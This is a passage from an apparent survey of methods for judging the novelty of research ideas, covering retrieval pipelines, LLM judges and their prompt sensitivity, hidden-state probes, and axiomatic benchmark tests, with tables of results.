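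These results suggest that ranking matters a lot, but the size of the drop is puzzling. The general-relevance version shared about eight of its ten papers with the full system, so the other two would have had to be decisive for most of the ideas. The test also included no new ideas, so a program that called everything old would have scored 100%, and we can't tell how many new ideas the full system would wrongly reject.

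### Building a written comparison

Afzal and colleagues designed their system for finished papers under peer review, which give it more material than a short idea does. In the first stage, a program extracts the paper's title, abstract, reference list and the sentences that cite other work.

The second stage collects related papers. It starts with the works the submission cites and adds results from five keyword queries written by GPT-4.1, a 2025 language model. It removes papers that appeared after the submission date or have the same title, since these could be the submission itself. The system ranks the remaining papers using embeddings, then a language model re-ranks them with an emphasis on methods, problems and claims of novelty. The top 20 go on to the next stage. The system then downloads those papers and extracts their introductions, so the comparison doesn't rely only on abstracts.

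In the third stage, GPT-4.1 goes through four steps:

- It summarizes each paper under six headings: methods, problems, datasets, results, evaluation and claims of novelty.
- It organizes the summaries of related work into an overview of the field.
- It compares each contribution that the submission claims with the most similar earlier work.
- It writes a paragraph-long assessment with citations.

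The researchers based the instructions on their reading of real reviews. Good reviewers checked authors' descriptions of earlier work, so the researchers prompt the model to separate the differences authors claim from those it can verify itself.

The test used 182 submissions to ICLR 2025 whose reviews discussed novelty. GPT-4.1 extracted the main judgments from the human reviews, then rated how well each system's assessment matched them. One measure was whether the assessment gave similar reasons, and another was whether it reached the same conclusion about novelty. The researchers also compared human reviewers of the same paper with one another. They used three automated baselines:

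- OpenReviewer, a model trained on 79,000 expert reviews, which does not search the literature;
- DeepReviewer, which does search, and whose training data included the test papers;
- the novelty classifier from Scideator, designed for short ideas and given only titles and abstracts here.

| | Similar reasons | Same conclusion | More positive than the reviewer | More negative than the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
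| Afzal and colleagues | 86.5% | 75.3% | 16.3% | 3.0% |
| Another human reviewer | 65.1% | 62.8% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepReviewer | 50.6% | 51.5% | 21.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenReviewer | 42.4% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 15.3% |
| Scideator | 23.7% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 20.5% |

The system's assessments matched those of human reviewers better than the reviewers' matched one another, but this doesn't mean the system judges novelty better. Afzal and colleagues suggest that its assessments partly match every reviewer's because they cover methods, applications and prior work for every paper, whereas individual reviewers often focus on one of these. In addition, GPT-4.1 wrote the system's assessments, rewrote the human judgments in a uniform style and acted as the judge. The researchers also developed their instructions from reviews of the same 182 papers.

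The results were less dramatic in a smaller test, where three PhD students compared pairs of assessments without relying on GPT-4.1's ratings. They preferred the system's assessment to the human reviewer's in 36% of comparisons and called 41% a tie.

Most of the improvement came from the detailed instructions. GPT-4.1 agreed with the reviewers' conclusions 24.7% of the time with a simple prompt and 71.5% with the detailed one. The six-heading summaries raised agreement to 76.0%, and the overview of the field left it almost unchanged at 75.3%. These figures do not measure the search's contribution separately.

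The researchers examined how the search results depend on the submission's own references. On 100 submissions, keyword search without those references recovered only 32% of the top ten papers that the full system found. The method may therefore work less well on a newly generated idea, which may have no references.

### Comparing one claim at a time

A paper can combine an old method with a new result, so several systems judge each claim separately instead of giving the whole paper a single verdict.

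NovaScore, which Ai, Gong and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for news articles. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the program breaks an article into small units of content. It retrieves up to five similar units for each one from a bank built from earlier articles, ignoring any with a similarity below 0.6, and decides whether the unit is new. It then combines these decisions, weighted by each unit's importance, into a score between 0 and 1. An article that repeats ten background facts but reports one major new event could still score fairly high. An argument may be harder to divide up than a news article, which consists largely of separate facts. Its premises can all be familiar even if nobody has put them together before.

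OpenNovelty, by Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), applies a similar approach to scientific papers but uses larger units. It extracts a paper's central task and one to three claimed contributions, then searches for each separately. It keeps the top 50 papers for the task and the top ten for each contribution, compares them with the submission, and produces a report that links its conclusions to evidence.

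Designers of such systems have to decide how much of a paper earlier work must cover before the paper no longer counts as novel. Liu and colleagues built a version of OpenNovelty's method that rejected a proposal only if earlier work covered every contribution. When they changed the rule to reject a proposal if any contribution was covered, the false alarm rate rose from 11.5% to 55.8%. Most good research builds on earlier work, so a rule that rejects any overlap will reject much of it.

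Their own system, ClaimNov, uses a graded scale. A language model rates how fully each retrieved claim covers the candidate's claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage), and the program converts the rating to a number *e* between 0 and 1. It sorts these numbers from highest to lowest and calculates

coverage = (*e*₁ + 0.5*e*₂ + 0.25*e*₃ + …) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)

The novelty of the claim is one minus its coverage. Suppose one of ten earlier papers contains the whole claim and the other nine are unrelated. Coverage is then about 0.5, so the claim gets a novelty of about 0.5 even though someone has already published it. The formula gives the best match the most weight, but the unrelated papers still lower the coverage. To avoid relying on this number alone, ClaimNov gives a stronger language model the full list of claims, matches and sources and asks it for the final verdict.

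Tian and Liang (2026), in *NoveltyScope*, combine claim-by-claim comparison with a kind of debate. Their system extracts at most two contributions and searches a fixed collection of papers by keywords and by embeddings. To merge the two ranked lists, it gives each paper a score for each query:

score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

The program adds up these scores over all its queries. A language model then compares each contribution with the highest-scoring papers and checks whether any of them can refute its novelty. If one can, the model has to quote matching passages from that paper and the paper being scored, and the program checks that the quotations appear in the stored text. One copy of the model writes a case for low novelty, another writes a case for high novelty, a third gives a score from 1 to 5, and a fourth checks the score and can request one revision.

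The researchers tested the system on 50 papers, ten for each score from 1 to 5, with labels derived from expert reviews. The figures below are average errors, so lower is better.

| Scoring method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity alone | 1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one judge | 1.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, four roles | 1.26 |
| Qwen3, one judge | 1.22 |
| Qwen3, four roles | 1.16 |

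The four-role versions did better than single judges, although their instructions also differed in other ways. All these errors are large. On a set with equal numbers of each score, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2, and only the best version beat that, by very little. Random guessing would give 1.6, slightly better than embedding similarity. The quoted passages may still help a human reviewer, but the scores were barely informative on this test.

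### Why an empty search proves little

One earlier paper that contains an idea is enough to show that the idea is old, but even a long search that finds no such paper can't show that the idea is new, because it may have missed one.

In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found a clear effect of this asymmetry in human and AI reviews of 600 machine-learning papers. Their program extracted each reviewer's statements about novelty, searched Semantic Scholar for related work, and had a language model rate how well the results supported each statement. Statements that a paper was novel got better support than statements that it was not, for every type of reviewer. They explain that a claim of novelty looks well supported whenever the search finds no close match, whereas a claim that a paper is not novel gets full support only if the search finds the specific work that came first.

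This can reward reviewers for praising papers. SEA, an automated reviewer, got the highest novelty score in the study, and it called the work novel in 83% of its statements about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers. The same asymmetry may help explain why the system by Afzal and colleagues was too positive about novelty far more often than too negative.

How much an empty search tells us depends on how often the search would have found a predecessor if there was one. Suppose half of all candidates are old and the search finds the predecessor of an old idea with probability *r*. If it never reports a false match, then after an empty search

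probability that the idea is old = (1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*)

An empty search lowers the probability from 50% to about 9% if *r* = 0.9, but only to about 40% if *r* = 0.34.

The lower figure may be realistic. In an audit by experienced researchers, Phan and colleagues' search had recovered only 34% of the works that reviewers cited, and the auditors considered the evidence sufficient for just 17% of the statements about novelty. Not every work that a reviewer cites is a predecessor, so 34% is only a rough stand-in for *r*, but it shows that a search that looks reasonable can still perform poorly.

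Tian and Liang try to address this problem in their instructions to NoveltyScope's judges. The judges must not treat a lack of refutations or a small number of search results as evidence that a paper is new. To argue for high novelty, they must name a specific difference from earlier work. This prevents the crudest mistake, but the judges still compare the paper only with those the search found.

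### Four ways to miss Rawls

A check can recognize the role-blind proposal as old only if it finds Rawls's work, or a summary of it, and then identifies the argument as the same. It can fail because the source isn't in the index, the query uses different words, the source ranks too low, or the comparison misjudges the overlap. If a check had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each of these four failures, it would catch only 41% of old ideas.

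The first obstacle is that a search can find only what its index contains. NoveltyScope's collection had 1,167 records, gathered as related work for its machine-learning test papers, so it almost certainly didn't include *A Theory of Justice*. A larger index might list the book, but that wouldn't help much if the search covered only titles and abstracts and the book's entry didn't describe the argument. Tian and Liang warn that their search can miss a mechanism that a paper describes only in its technical sections.

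An index can also contain papers that aren't prior work. NoveltyScope doesn't exclude papers published after the one it is checking, so it could treat a later paper as a predecessor. In the study by Phan and colleagues, the search returned the paper under review itself in 56% to 70% of reviews.

Even if Rawls's work is in the index, a search may not find it, because keywords taken from the proposal would mostly return engineering papers. NoveltyScope's instructions may help, because they call for queries that describe a contribution in general terms. A query such as "choosing rules without knowing one's own position" is much closer to how a philosopher would describe the idea. The AI Scientist's model could search for Rawls by name, but only if it had already linked the proposal to his work. The system by Afzal and colleagues would lose one of its best sources of related work, because the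 proposal has no references.

Rawls could also turn up in the results but rank too low for the comparison. The Idea Novelty Checker ranks papers that share an idea's domain and purpose above those that share only its mechanism. Ten papers on designing rules for multi-agent systems could push Rawls off the list, even if none of them contained his argument. NoveltyScope's formula has a similar effect. A summary of Rawls that came first in the embedding search but was missing from the keyword search would score 1/61, or about 0.016, while an engineering paper that came 20th in both would score 2/80, or 0.025. By contrast, *The AI Scientist-v2* sorts its search results by citations, according to Liu and colleagues. That would favor a book as famous as Rawls's but rank an obscure predecessor low.

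Finally, even when the model is given Rawls, it may misjudge the overlap. Si, Yang and Hashimoto check whether an earlier paper addresses the same problem with the same approach. A model could reasonably answer no for Rawls, because designing software agents is a different problem from designing a society. A model can also overstate the overlap. In a sample report by Tian and Liang, NoveltyScope flagged an earlier language model as overlapping with a system for matching images and text. The quoted passages showed a shared mechanism, but only for the language half of the system, so they didn't refute the novelty of the whole contribution.

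The Idea Novelty Checker counts an idea as novel if it applies known facets to a new domain, and the role-blind proposal applies Rawls's reasoning to multi-agent systems. The system could therefore find Rawls, describe the overlap correctly and still return "novel". A person who read the explanation would learn where the argument came from, but a pipeline that used only the verdict would pass the proposal along as a new idea.

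## Language models as judges of originality

The developer of an LLM judge chooses the wording of instructions instead of a pool and a formula, and small changes in that wording can reverse the verdict.

### Building a judge

Most judges start with a rubric, a written standard for the verdict. In their standard prompt, Sternlicht and colleagues tell the model to act as a senior reviewer for an AI conference and to ignore everything except novelty. An idea can qualify by introducing something absent from existing knowledge, by combining existing things in a non-trivial way, or by applying an established approach to a new problem area. The prompt also includes rules to prevent the model from giving credit too easily. For example, stringing together common methods does not count unless the combination is highly unusual, and the model may not give credit for what the idea could become if developed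 differently. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a 0 or a 1.

*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) uses a five-point scale instead. A 1 means every aspect of the idea already exists in earlier work, and a 5 means the idea is highly innovative and may open up new research directions. An idea that applies known approaches to a new context gets a 3, as the role-blind proposal probably would. Under the yes-or-no prompt, a judge could call the proposal novel because it takes Rawls's argument into a new area, or not novel because the step is trivial. Two judges who both know Rawls's work well could still disagree because of their rubrics.

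Language models are often better at comparing two ideas than at rating one on a scale. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had models predict the review scores of 1,200 ICLR submissions and found the predictions poorly calibrated. The models did better when given one accepted and one rejected paper and asked to identify the accepted one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time and GPT-4o 61.1%, against 50% for guessing. However, this test measured acceptance rather than novelty, and pairwise judging produces a winner even when both ideas are old.

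The order of the two ideas can affect the verdict, so careful developers run each comparison both ways. Sternlicht and colleagues call the judge three times in each order. The idea with more of the six votes wins, and an even split counts as a tie, so a judge that always picked the first idea would tie every time. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which presents a system of LLM agents that generate research ideas, also uses both orders and allows ties, and it instructs the judge to ignore length and formatting. To check the judge, two researchers ranked proposals on ten topics.

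Taking the majority of repeated votes reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If each of three independent votes has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 22% of the time.

A developer can rank many ideas by running a tournament. Comparing every pair among 1,200 papers would take 719,400 comparisons. Si and colleagues used a Swiss system, as in chess, where each round pairs ideas with similar scores so far and gives the winner a point. Five rounds take only 3,000 comparisons. To check the method, the researchers compared the average review scores of the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked papers. The gap was 0.56 points after one round, 1.73 after five and 1.30 after six, so they settled on five. Each figure is based on only 20 papers, so the differences could be chance. When one of the researchers picked the best generated ideas by hand, only 17 of the 49 matched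 the tournament's choices.

Developers can also use human ratings to improve a judge. The simplest way is to put rated examples in the prompt, as Shahid and colleagues did. Fine-tuning adjusts the model itself to bring its verdicts closer to the human ones, but the model may lose other abilities. *NovBench* (2026), a benchmark of written novelty assessments, found that fine-tuned models often had trouble following instructions. Outside science, Saakyan and colleagues tested prompted and fine-tuned judges on expressions in creative writing. The strongest models did much better than chance overall, but had particular trouble spotting expressions that didn't suit their context.

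### Changing one thing at a time

Developers mostly test judges on papers written by people. Sternlicht and colleagues ran a controlled study that also included generated ideas, changing one design choice at a time from a standard setup.

The labels come from the text of ICLR 2026 reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted passages in which reviewers called a contribution new or not new. A submission counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with an average rating in the top 10% of its research area. A submission counted as less novel if most of its reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and the conference rejected it with an average rating in the bottom 10%. A PhD student checked 50 of the extracted passages and agreed with the model on 47.

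This produced 154 novel and 145 less novel papers, which make up the human-only set. For the human-plus-generated set, the researchers kept the 154 novel papers and replaced the others with 154 ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model received only the name of a research area and wrote each idea in one attempt, without searching the literature. The researchers assumed that every generated idea was less novel than every novel paper. For pairwise judging, they matched ideas from the same research area.

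All the ideas were written as abstracts. The researchers removed experimental results from the human ones, because a generator that has run no experiments could only invent its own. They left in some of the authors' self-promotion, which may matter. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) found that such claims were associated with higher originality scores.

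The six judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their training data ended before the submission deadline, so it could not have included the reviews.

The largest effects came from two short prompts. One tells the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference found one of the ideas novel and the other not, and asks which one they found novel. The other asks which idea is novel without mentioning reviewers. The table gives the percentage of human-plus-generated pairs that each judge got right, with ties counted as wrong.

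| Judge | Standard prompt | "Which was judged novel?" | "Which is novel?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6 | 60.4 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.0 | 92.2 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.0 | 79.2 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

GPT-5.4 got 144 of the 154 pairs right when the prompt mentioned the reviewers and 63 when it didn't, a gap of 52.6 percentage points. Its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. A single word could also make a large difference. GPT-5.4's accuracy was only 59.7% when the prompt asked which idea reviewers had judged *more* novel.

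Mentioning reviewers may help because it changes the task. Only one idea in each pair ever went to reviewers, so a judge could do well by picking the one that looks like a successful conference paper. To test whether writing style explained the gap, the researchers rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. The gap for GPT-5.4 grew: it was right 90.3% of the time when the prompt mentioned reviewers and 22.1% when it didn't. Surface style is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a plan based on a real paper might still be more specific than one based on a generated abstract.

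Testing on human papers alone would have misidentified the steadier judge. On the human-only pairs, switching between the same two prompts changed GPT-5.4's results by about 7 points and Opus 4.6's by 21. On the pairs with generated ideas, Opus 4.6's results changed by 27 points and GPT-5.4's by almost twice as much. Judges may also err consistently in favor of generated ideas. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* found that judges preferred generated research questions that experts rated lower.

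The guardrails in the standard prompt helped in some settings and hurt in others. Removing them lowered every judge's accuracy on the generated pairs by 6 to 21 points. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that generated ideas may tend to be the simple combinations that the guardrails warn against.

For pointwise judging, the study reports macro-F1. The F1 score for the "novel" class is

F1 = 2 × correct "novel" verdicts / (all "novel" verdicts + all ideas labeled novel)

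and macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the corresponding one for "not novel". A perfect judge gets 1. On a set with equal numbers of both kinds, a judge that calls everything novel gets 0.33, even though half its verdicts are right.

On the human-only set, removing the guardrails raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 from 0.67 to 0.77 but lowered Opus 4.6's from 0.81 to 0.74. GPT-5.4 had been much weaker on the "novel" class than on the other, which suggests that it was rejecting too many good ideas and that looser criteria partly corrected this. A prompt tuned for one model may therefore make another perform worse.

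Other changes mattered less. Reducing the models' reasoning effort never lowered accuracy by more than about 7 points, and sometimes raised it. Taking fewer votes had little effect on most accuracy figures but produced more ties. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, tied on 18% of the generated pairs with six votes and 33% with two. The rankings of judges or generators can change depending on whether ties count as errors, count as half right or are excluded.

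To see how prompts affect comparisons between generators, the researchers paired ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family and again changed only the judge's prompt. On average, this changed a quarter to a third of the verdicts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the stronger Claude model's share of wins ranged from 38.3% to 66.9%. Some of that range may come from ties, which did not count as wins. Even so, depending on the prompt, a developer could report a large improvement or none from the same ideas, and a generator trained on the judge's verdicts would learn different things.

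### Related papers can mislead a judge

A judge should do better when given relevant papers. Sternlicht and colleagues had a model write five search queries for each idea and gave the judge one abstract per query. They excluded anything published after March 1, 2025, about six months before the submission deadline, so that the search wouldn't return early versions of the papers being tested.

The retrieved papers helped some judges. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.5 on the generated pairs, from 63.0% to 78.6%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 77.9% to 72.7% on the same pairs. To see how retrieval could make judgments worse, the researchers read GPT-5.4's reasoning in ten pointwise cases where all three votes were right without the papers and wrong with them.

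In five cases, the retrieved papers led GPT-5.4 to judge a novel idea unoriginal. One submission combined two known ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions. Without retrieval, the model recognized both measures as familiar but judged the combination new, as the reviewers did. When given papers on each measure, it described the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In other cases, it judged the rest of the contribution incremental because of a single paper with a similar framing.

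In the other five, the papers made an old idea look new. A generated proposal called ChemoSense would have a computer learn about taste and smell from their connections with images, language, sound and molecular structure. Without the papers, GPT-5.4 described this as a broad combination of known parts. After reading five papers that each covered only some of the proposal, it judged the whole proposal to be novel. The prompt probably encouraged this mistake, because the retrieval version included an instruction to judge novelty relative to the supplied papers.

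The role-blind proposal could be wrongly judged original in the same way. A model might link it to Rawls without help, then disregard the link because five engineering papers don't contain his argument. The ten cases don't show how often such errors occur, because the researchers picked them for the harm retrieval had done. GPT-5.4's overall macro-F1 on the full set rose slightly with retrieval, from 0.705 to 0.725.

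Five abstracts may be too few, so the researchers built a judge that could search arXiv without limit, using the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at very high reasoning effort. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on the human-plus-generated set, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with the standard five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. The judges used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching, but it shows that unlimited searching doesn't guarantee a better verdict.

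### Specialized checkers did worse and cost more

Sternlicht and colleagues also tested two prior-art checks: the Idea Novelty Checker by Shahid and colleagues, and the AI Scientist's repeated search. They ran both with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table shows the Opus 4.6 results.

| Method | Macro-F1, human-only | Macro-F1, human plus generated | Cost of judging both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, low reasoning effort | 0.739 | 0.854 | $5 |
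| Standard prompt | 0.806 | 0.889 | $28 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 0.560 | 0.642 | $61 |
| AI Scientist's check | 0.652 | 0.772 | $160 |

The cheapest prompted judge beat the specialized checkers by 8 to 29 points across both models and both sets, for as little as one thirty-second of the cost.

Different standards may explain part of this result. The labels distinguish work that reviewers at a top conference found original from work that they did not, and the prompted judges were instructed to apply that standard. The Idea Novelty Checker uses its own, more generous definition. With both models, it did much better on the "novel" class than on the other, as one would expect from a checker that labels too many ideas novel. The AI Scientist's check depended heavily on the model. On the human-only set, its F1 for novel ideas was 0.29 with GPT-5.4 and 0.74 with Opus 4.6.

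Specialized checks can do better when the task is to compare an idea with specific earlier papers. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an LLM judge that read the eight nearest abstracts wrongly rejected 11.8% of ideas that researchers went on to pursue. When the judge instead received ClaimNov's list of claims and matches, the figure fell to 1.5%. The checks worked from a fixed pool of papers, which made finding relevant work much less of a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the ideas, which may have affected the result.

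### Unstable verdicts and uncertain labels

The evidence of instability doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct. GPT-5.4 judged the same 154 pairs with both prompts and got 81 more right with one than with the other. Wrong labels would change the accuracy figures, but GPT-5.4 would still have changed its verdict on 86 pairs. Some of those changes may have been to or from a tie, but it tied on only four pairs with one prompt and 15 with the other, so at least 67 were complete reversals.

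The two prompts differ in meaning, since an idea can be novel even if reviewers failed to see it. That could explain occasional reversals, but it's a poor explanation for reversals on more than 40% of pairs, especially because a developer might reasonably use either prompt to find the more novel idea.

The accuracy figures are only as reliable as the labels. The human-only set contrasts some of the conference's best papers with some of its worst, so a judge could do well by recognizing quality rather than novelty. The generated ideas have no reviews, so their labels depend on the assumption that a quick idea from an older model is less novel than a paper that reviewers praised for its originality.

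To test this assumption, the researchers asked a computer science professor to compare 30 pairs without knowing where the ideas came from. The sample concentrated on likely problem cases, with all 21 pairs that Opus 4.6 had failed to get right with the standard prompt, four of its errors on ideas generated by GPT-5.4, and five pairs it had got right. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs and judged none of the generated ideas novel.

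This is good evidence that Opus 4.6's errors were real. But it comes from about five hours' work by one person, so it can't show how often experts would disagree with one another. Most of the labels also remain unchecked, and only four of the pairs came from a stronger generator, where the assumption is weaker. The professor might also have recognized some of the human ideas, which were abstracts of highly rated submissions.

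### Reading a verdict from the model's internal state

The studies so far treat the judge's written answer as its verdict. Schopf and colleagues argue that a model may hold better information about novelty than its answer expresses. They asked six models to use the five-point scale to rate ideas from RINoBench, a benchmark based on reviewers' novelty ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 mostly answered 3 or 4, and their macro-F1 scores were only 15.1 to 17.1 out of 100.

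The models' explanations were much better than their ratings. The explanations included roughly 60% to 80% of the points reviewers made about what was old and what was new. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the core components of an idea were well established but rated it 3, while the human rating was 1.

Think-Probe-Respond tries to get around the written rating in three steps:

1. The model reads the idea, the related papers and a verbal description of each novelty level, then reasons about the idea without giving a number.
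2. When the reasoning ends, a program copies the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes on the way to its next word. A small classifier predicts the human rating from this list.
3. The program adds the description of the predicted level to the model's text, and the model continues from there and writes a justification.

The classifier uses logistic regression. If *h* is the hidden state, then in the standard form of this method

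probability of rating *c* = exp(*w*₍c₎ · *h* + *b*₍c₎) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ · *h* + *b*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the five ratings. Training on ideas with human ratings sets the weights *w* and the constants *b*, while the language model itself stays unchanged. This makes the method much cheaper than fine-tuning. But it needs access to the hidden state, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their commercial models.

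Schopf and colleagues therefore tested it on nine open models: three sizes of Gemma 3, two of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen3, and GPT-OSS-20B. It beat every alternative, including fine-tuning, on every model, with a macro-F1 of 20.0 to 25.2. The reported average gain of 22.30% over the best alternative is relative and corresponds to about four macro-F1 points. Picking one of the five ratings at random would give a macro-F1 of at most about 20, so even the best result is poor.

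Think-Probe-Respond does use the whole scale more evenly, although the Qwen3 models still never correctly identified an idea rated 1. The average distance from the human rating did not improve. It was 1.0 or 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 to 1.1 with ordinary prompts. Schopf and colleagues object that this measure rewards a judge for always staying near the middle. The objection is fair, but the lack of improvement also means that the method's extra 1s and 5s were often far off.

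They interpret the hidden state as containing a belief about novelty that forms as the model reasons. The evidence for this is mixed. Across the nine models, the average macro-F1 was 22.3 at the end of the reasoning, but it was already 20.0 at the first word and about 19 at three points in between. A belief that developed steadily should produce a steadier rise. They also use test-set results to justify reading the state at the end, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

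The classifier could also be detecting a model's familiarity with an idea rather than the idea's novelty. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked four of the nine models to name a paper that answered each idea's research question. Depending on the model, 3% to 29% of the answers suggested that it recognized the submission or a later paper on the same question. Newer models recognized highly rated ideas more often than poorly rated ones, so familiarity could help a classifier predict the human rating.

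Zyskind also reached a similar score, a macro-F1 of 24.3, without any hidden states. The method averages ratings by six newer models with estimates based on the probabilities that three models gave to each rating. It then uses 215 ideas with human ratings to set the boundaries between the five levels. Hidden states still seem to improve scores for some models. When Zyskind used only the written output of a single open model, Think-Probe-Respond did better for all four models tested. The difference was large for Gemma 3 27B (25.2 against 12.7) but negligible for Qwen3 32B (21.1 against 21.0).

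### Newer models

Neither Sternlicht and colleagues nor Schopf and colleagues tested more recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which may not be as sensitive to the same prompts. Zyskind tested both models, along with GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, but on different tasks. On the five-point scale, the six models still gave none of the RINoBench test ideas a 5.

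The models were much better at saying whether anyone had already studied a question when they had to answer yes or no. Zyskind took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers and hid those papers from the models' searches. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered "no" for 98% of them. When the prompt was instead a researcher's ordinary request for advice, only 8% of Astra's answers plainly said that the question was open. Most of the others acknowledged this but said that related work had already answered most of the question. The gap between results from the two prompts was at least 30 percentage points for all six models.

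Closely related papers were a major cause of the hedging, as they were when retrieval made GPT-5.4 dismiss new ideas. In another test, Zyskind took questions from published papers and changed one or two core parts so that the questions were open again. Each model received the original paper and three others on the same topic. When Zyskind replaced the original with a less similar paper, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. The yes-or-no verdicts changed little, with the models calling the questions open in 97% of cases with the original paper and 91% without it.

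Zyskind paired 40 questions that papers had already answered with 40 altered versions that were still open, and gave the models the same loosely related papers for both. The models' estimates of whether someone had studied a question separated the two groups fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.84. Their novelty grades for the same questions had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Most of the questions concerned machine learning, and the models had to recall the answering papers from memory. If the result holds for other ideas, a developer who wants to catch old ones would do better to ask a model whether anyone has already done the work than to ask how novel it is.

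## Whether scores respond to changes in the prior work

The accuracy figures for LLM judges depend on novelty labels, which are hard to assign. Liu and Zhai designed a benchmark that doesn't need them. They keep a paper the same, change the reference pool, and check whether the paper's score moves in the right direction. For example, adding a copy of the paper to the pool should lower the paper's score, however novel it was to begin with.

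Software testers use the same idea when they can't easily find out a program's correct output. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed building new test cases from a program's earlier inputs and outputs. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to 100 digits, but a correct program should give the same answer for 1.234 and π − 1.234. In *Diagnostic Evaluation of Information Retrieval Models*, Fang, Tao and Zhai also developed a way to diagnose weaknesses in the formulas that search engines use to rank results.

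### Three axioms

Liu and Zhai call their requirements axioms. Let *s*(*x*, *C*) be the score of paper *x* against pool *C*. The redundancy axiom requires a paper to score lower once the pool contains its content:

*s*(*x*, *C*⁺) < *s*(*x*, *C*)

where *C*⁺ is the pool after the researchers have added a copy of *x*, a paraphrase of it or some of its claims.

The relevance axiom requires a paper to score higher against literature that has less to do with it:

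*s*(*x*, *F*) > *s*(*x*, *C*)

where *F* is a pool from a different field.

The temporality axiom requires a paper to score lower against newer work than against older work, because ideas accumulate:

*s*(*x*, *newer papers*) < *s*(*x*, *older papers*)

The newer papers can include some published after *x* itself, which may have repeated its ideas or built on them.

One objection to the redundancy axiom is that some good papers combine known claims in a new way, so finding the separate claims in earlier work shouldn't make such a paper look old. Liu and Zhai reply that the axiom only requires the paper to score lower than it would if none of its claims were known, so it can still get a high score.

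### Ten tasks and ten systems

The papers come from an archive of Papers With Code, a site that tagged AI papers by research task. The benchmark uses ten tasks:

- in language processing, code generation, natural language understanding and hallucination;
- in computer vision, scene understanding, optical flow estimation, novel view synthesis and 3D object detection;
- in biomedicine, drug discovery, medical image analysis and EEG, the recording of electrical activity in the brain.

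Each task has between 1,165 and 1,862 papers. The researchers drew 100 papers at random from each task and scored each one against earlier papers on the same task.

They ran most of the tests on eight systems. Three are distance scores covered earlier: the minimum distance of Yin and colleagues (with a newer embedding model), Relative Neighbor Density, and the local outlier factor on paper titles. A fourth, SemNovel, flattens the embeddings into a two-dimensional map and measures distances there. The others are NovaScore, the AI Scientist's check, an LLM judge called RAG-Novelty, and ARC, a keyword comparison from the AutoResearchClaw research pipeline. For the AI Scientist's check, they recorded the probability the model gave to "novel" instead of its yes-or-no verdict, to detect small changes. They ran this check on only three tasks because it was expensive.

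The table shows the share of papers whose scores moved in the right direction. An unchanged score counts as a failure.

| System | Exact copy added | Paraphrase added | Quarter of claims added | Pool from distant field | References removed | Later papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Relative Neighbor Density | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
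| Local outlier factor | 0.52 | 0.50 | – | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| SemNovel | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NovaScore | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| AI Scientist's check | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| RAG-Novelty | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| ARC | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A score that went up or down at random would pass about half the time. ARC and RAG-Novelty mostly fell below that because their scores often didn't change.

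### Copies, paraphrases and scattered claims

Minimum distance handled paraphrases almost perfectly because a paraphrase nearly always became the original's new nearest neighbour. GPT-5-mini rewrote each title and abstract under instructions to share no phrase of more than four words with the original, but the paraphrases still had an average cosine distance of only about 0.10 from the originals. The nearest paper in the unaltered pool was 0.23 away on average.

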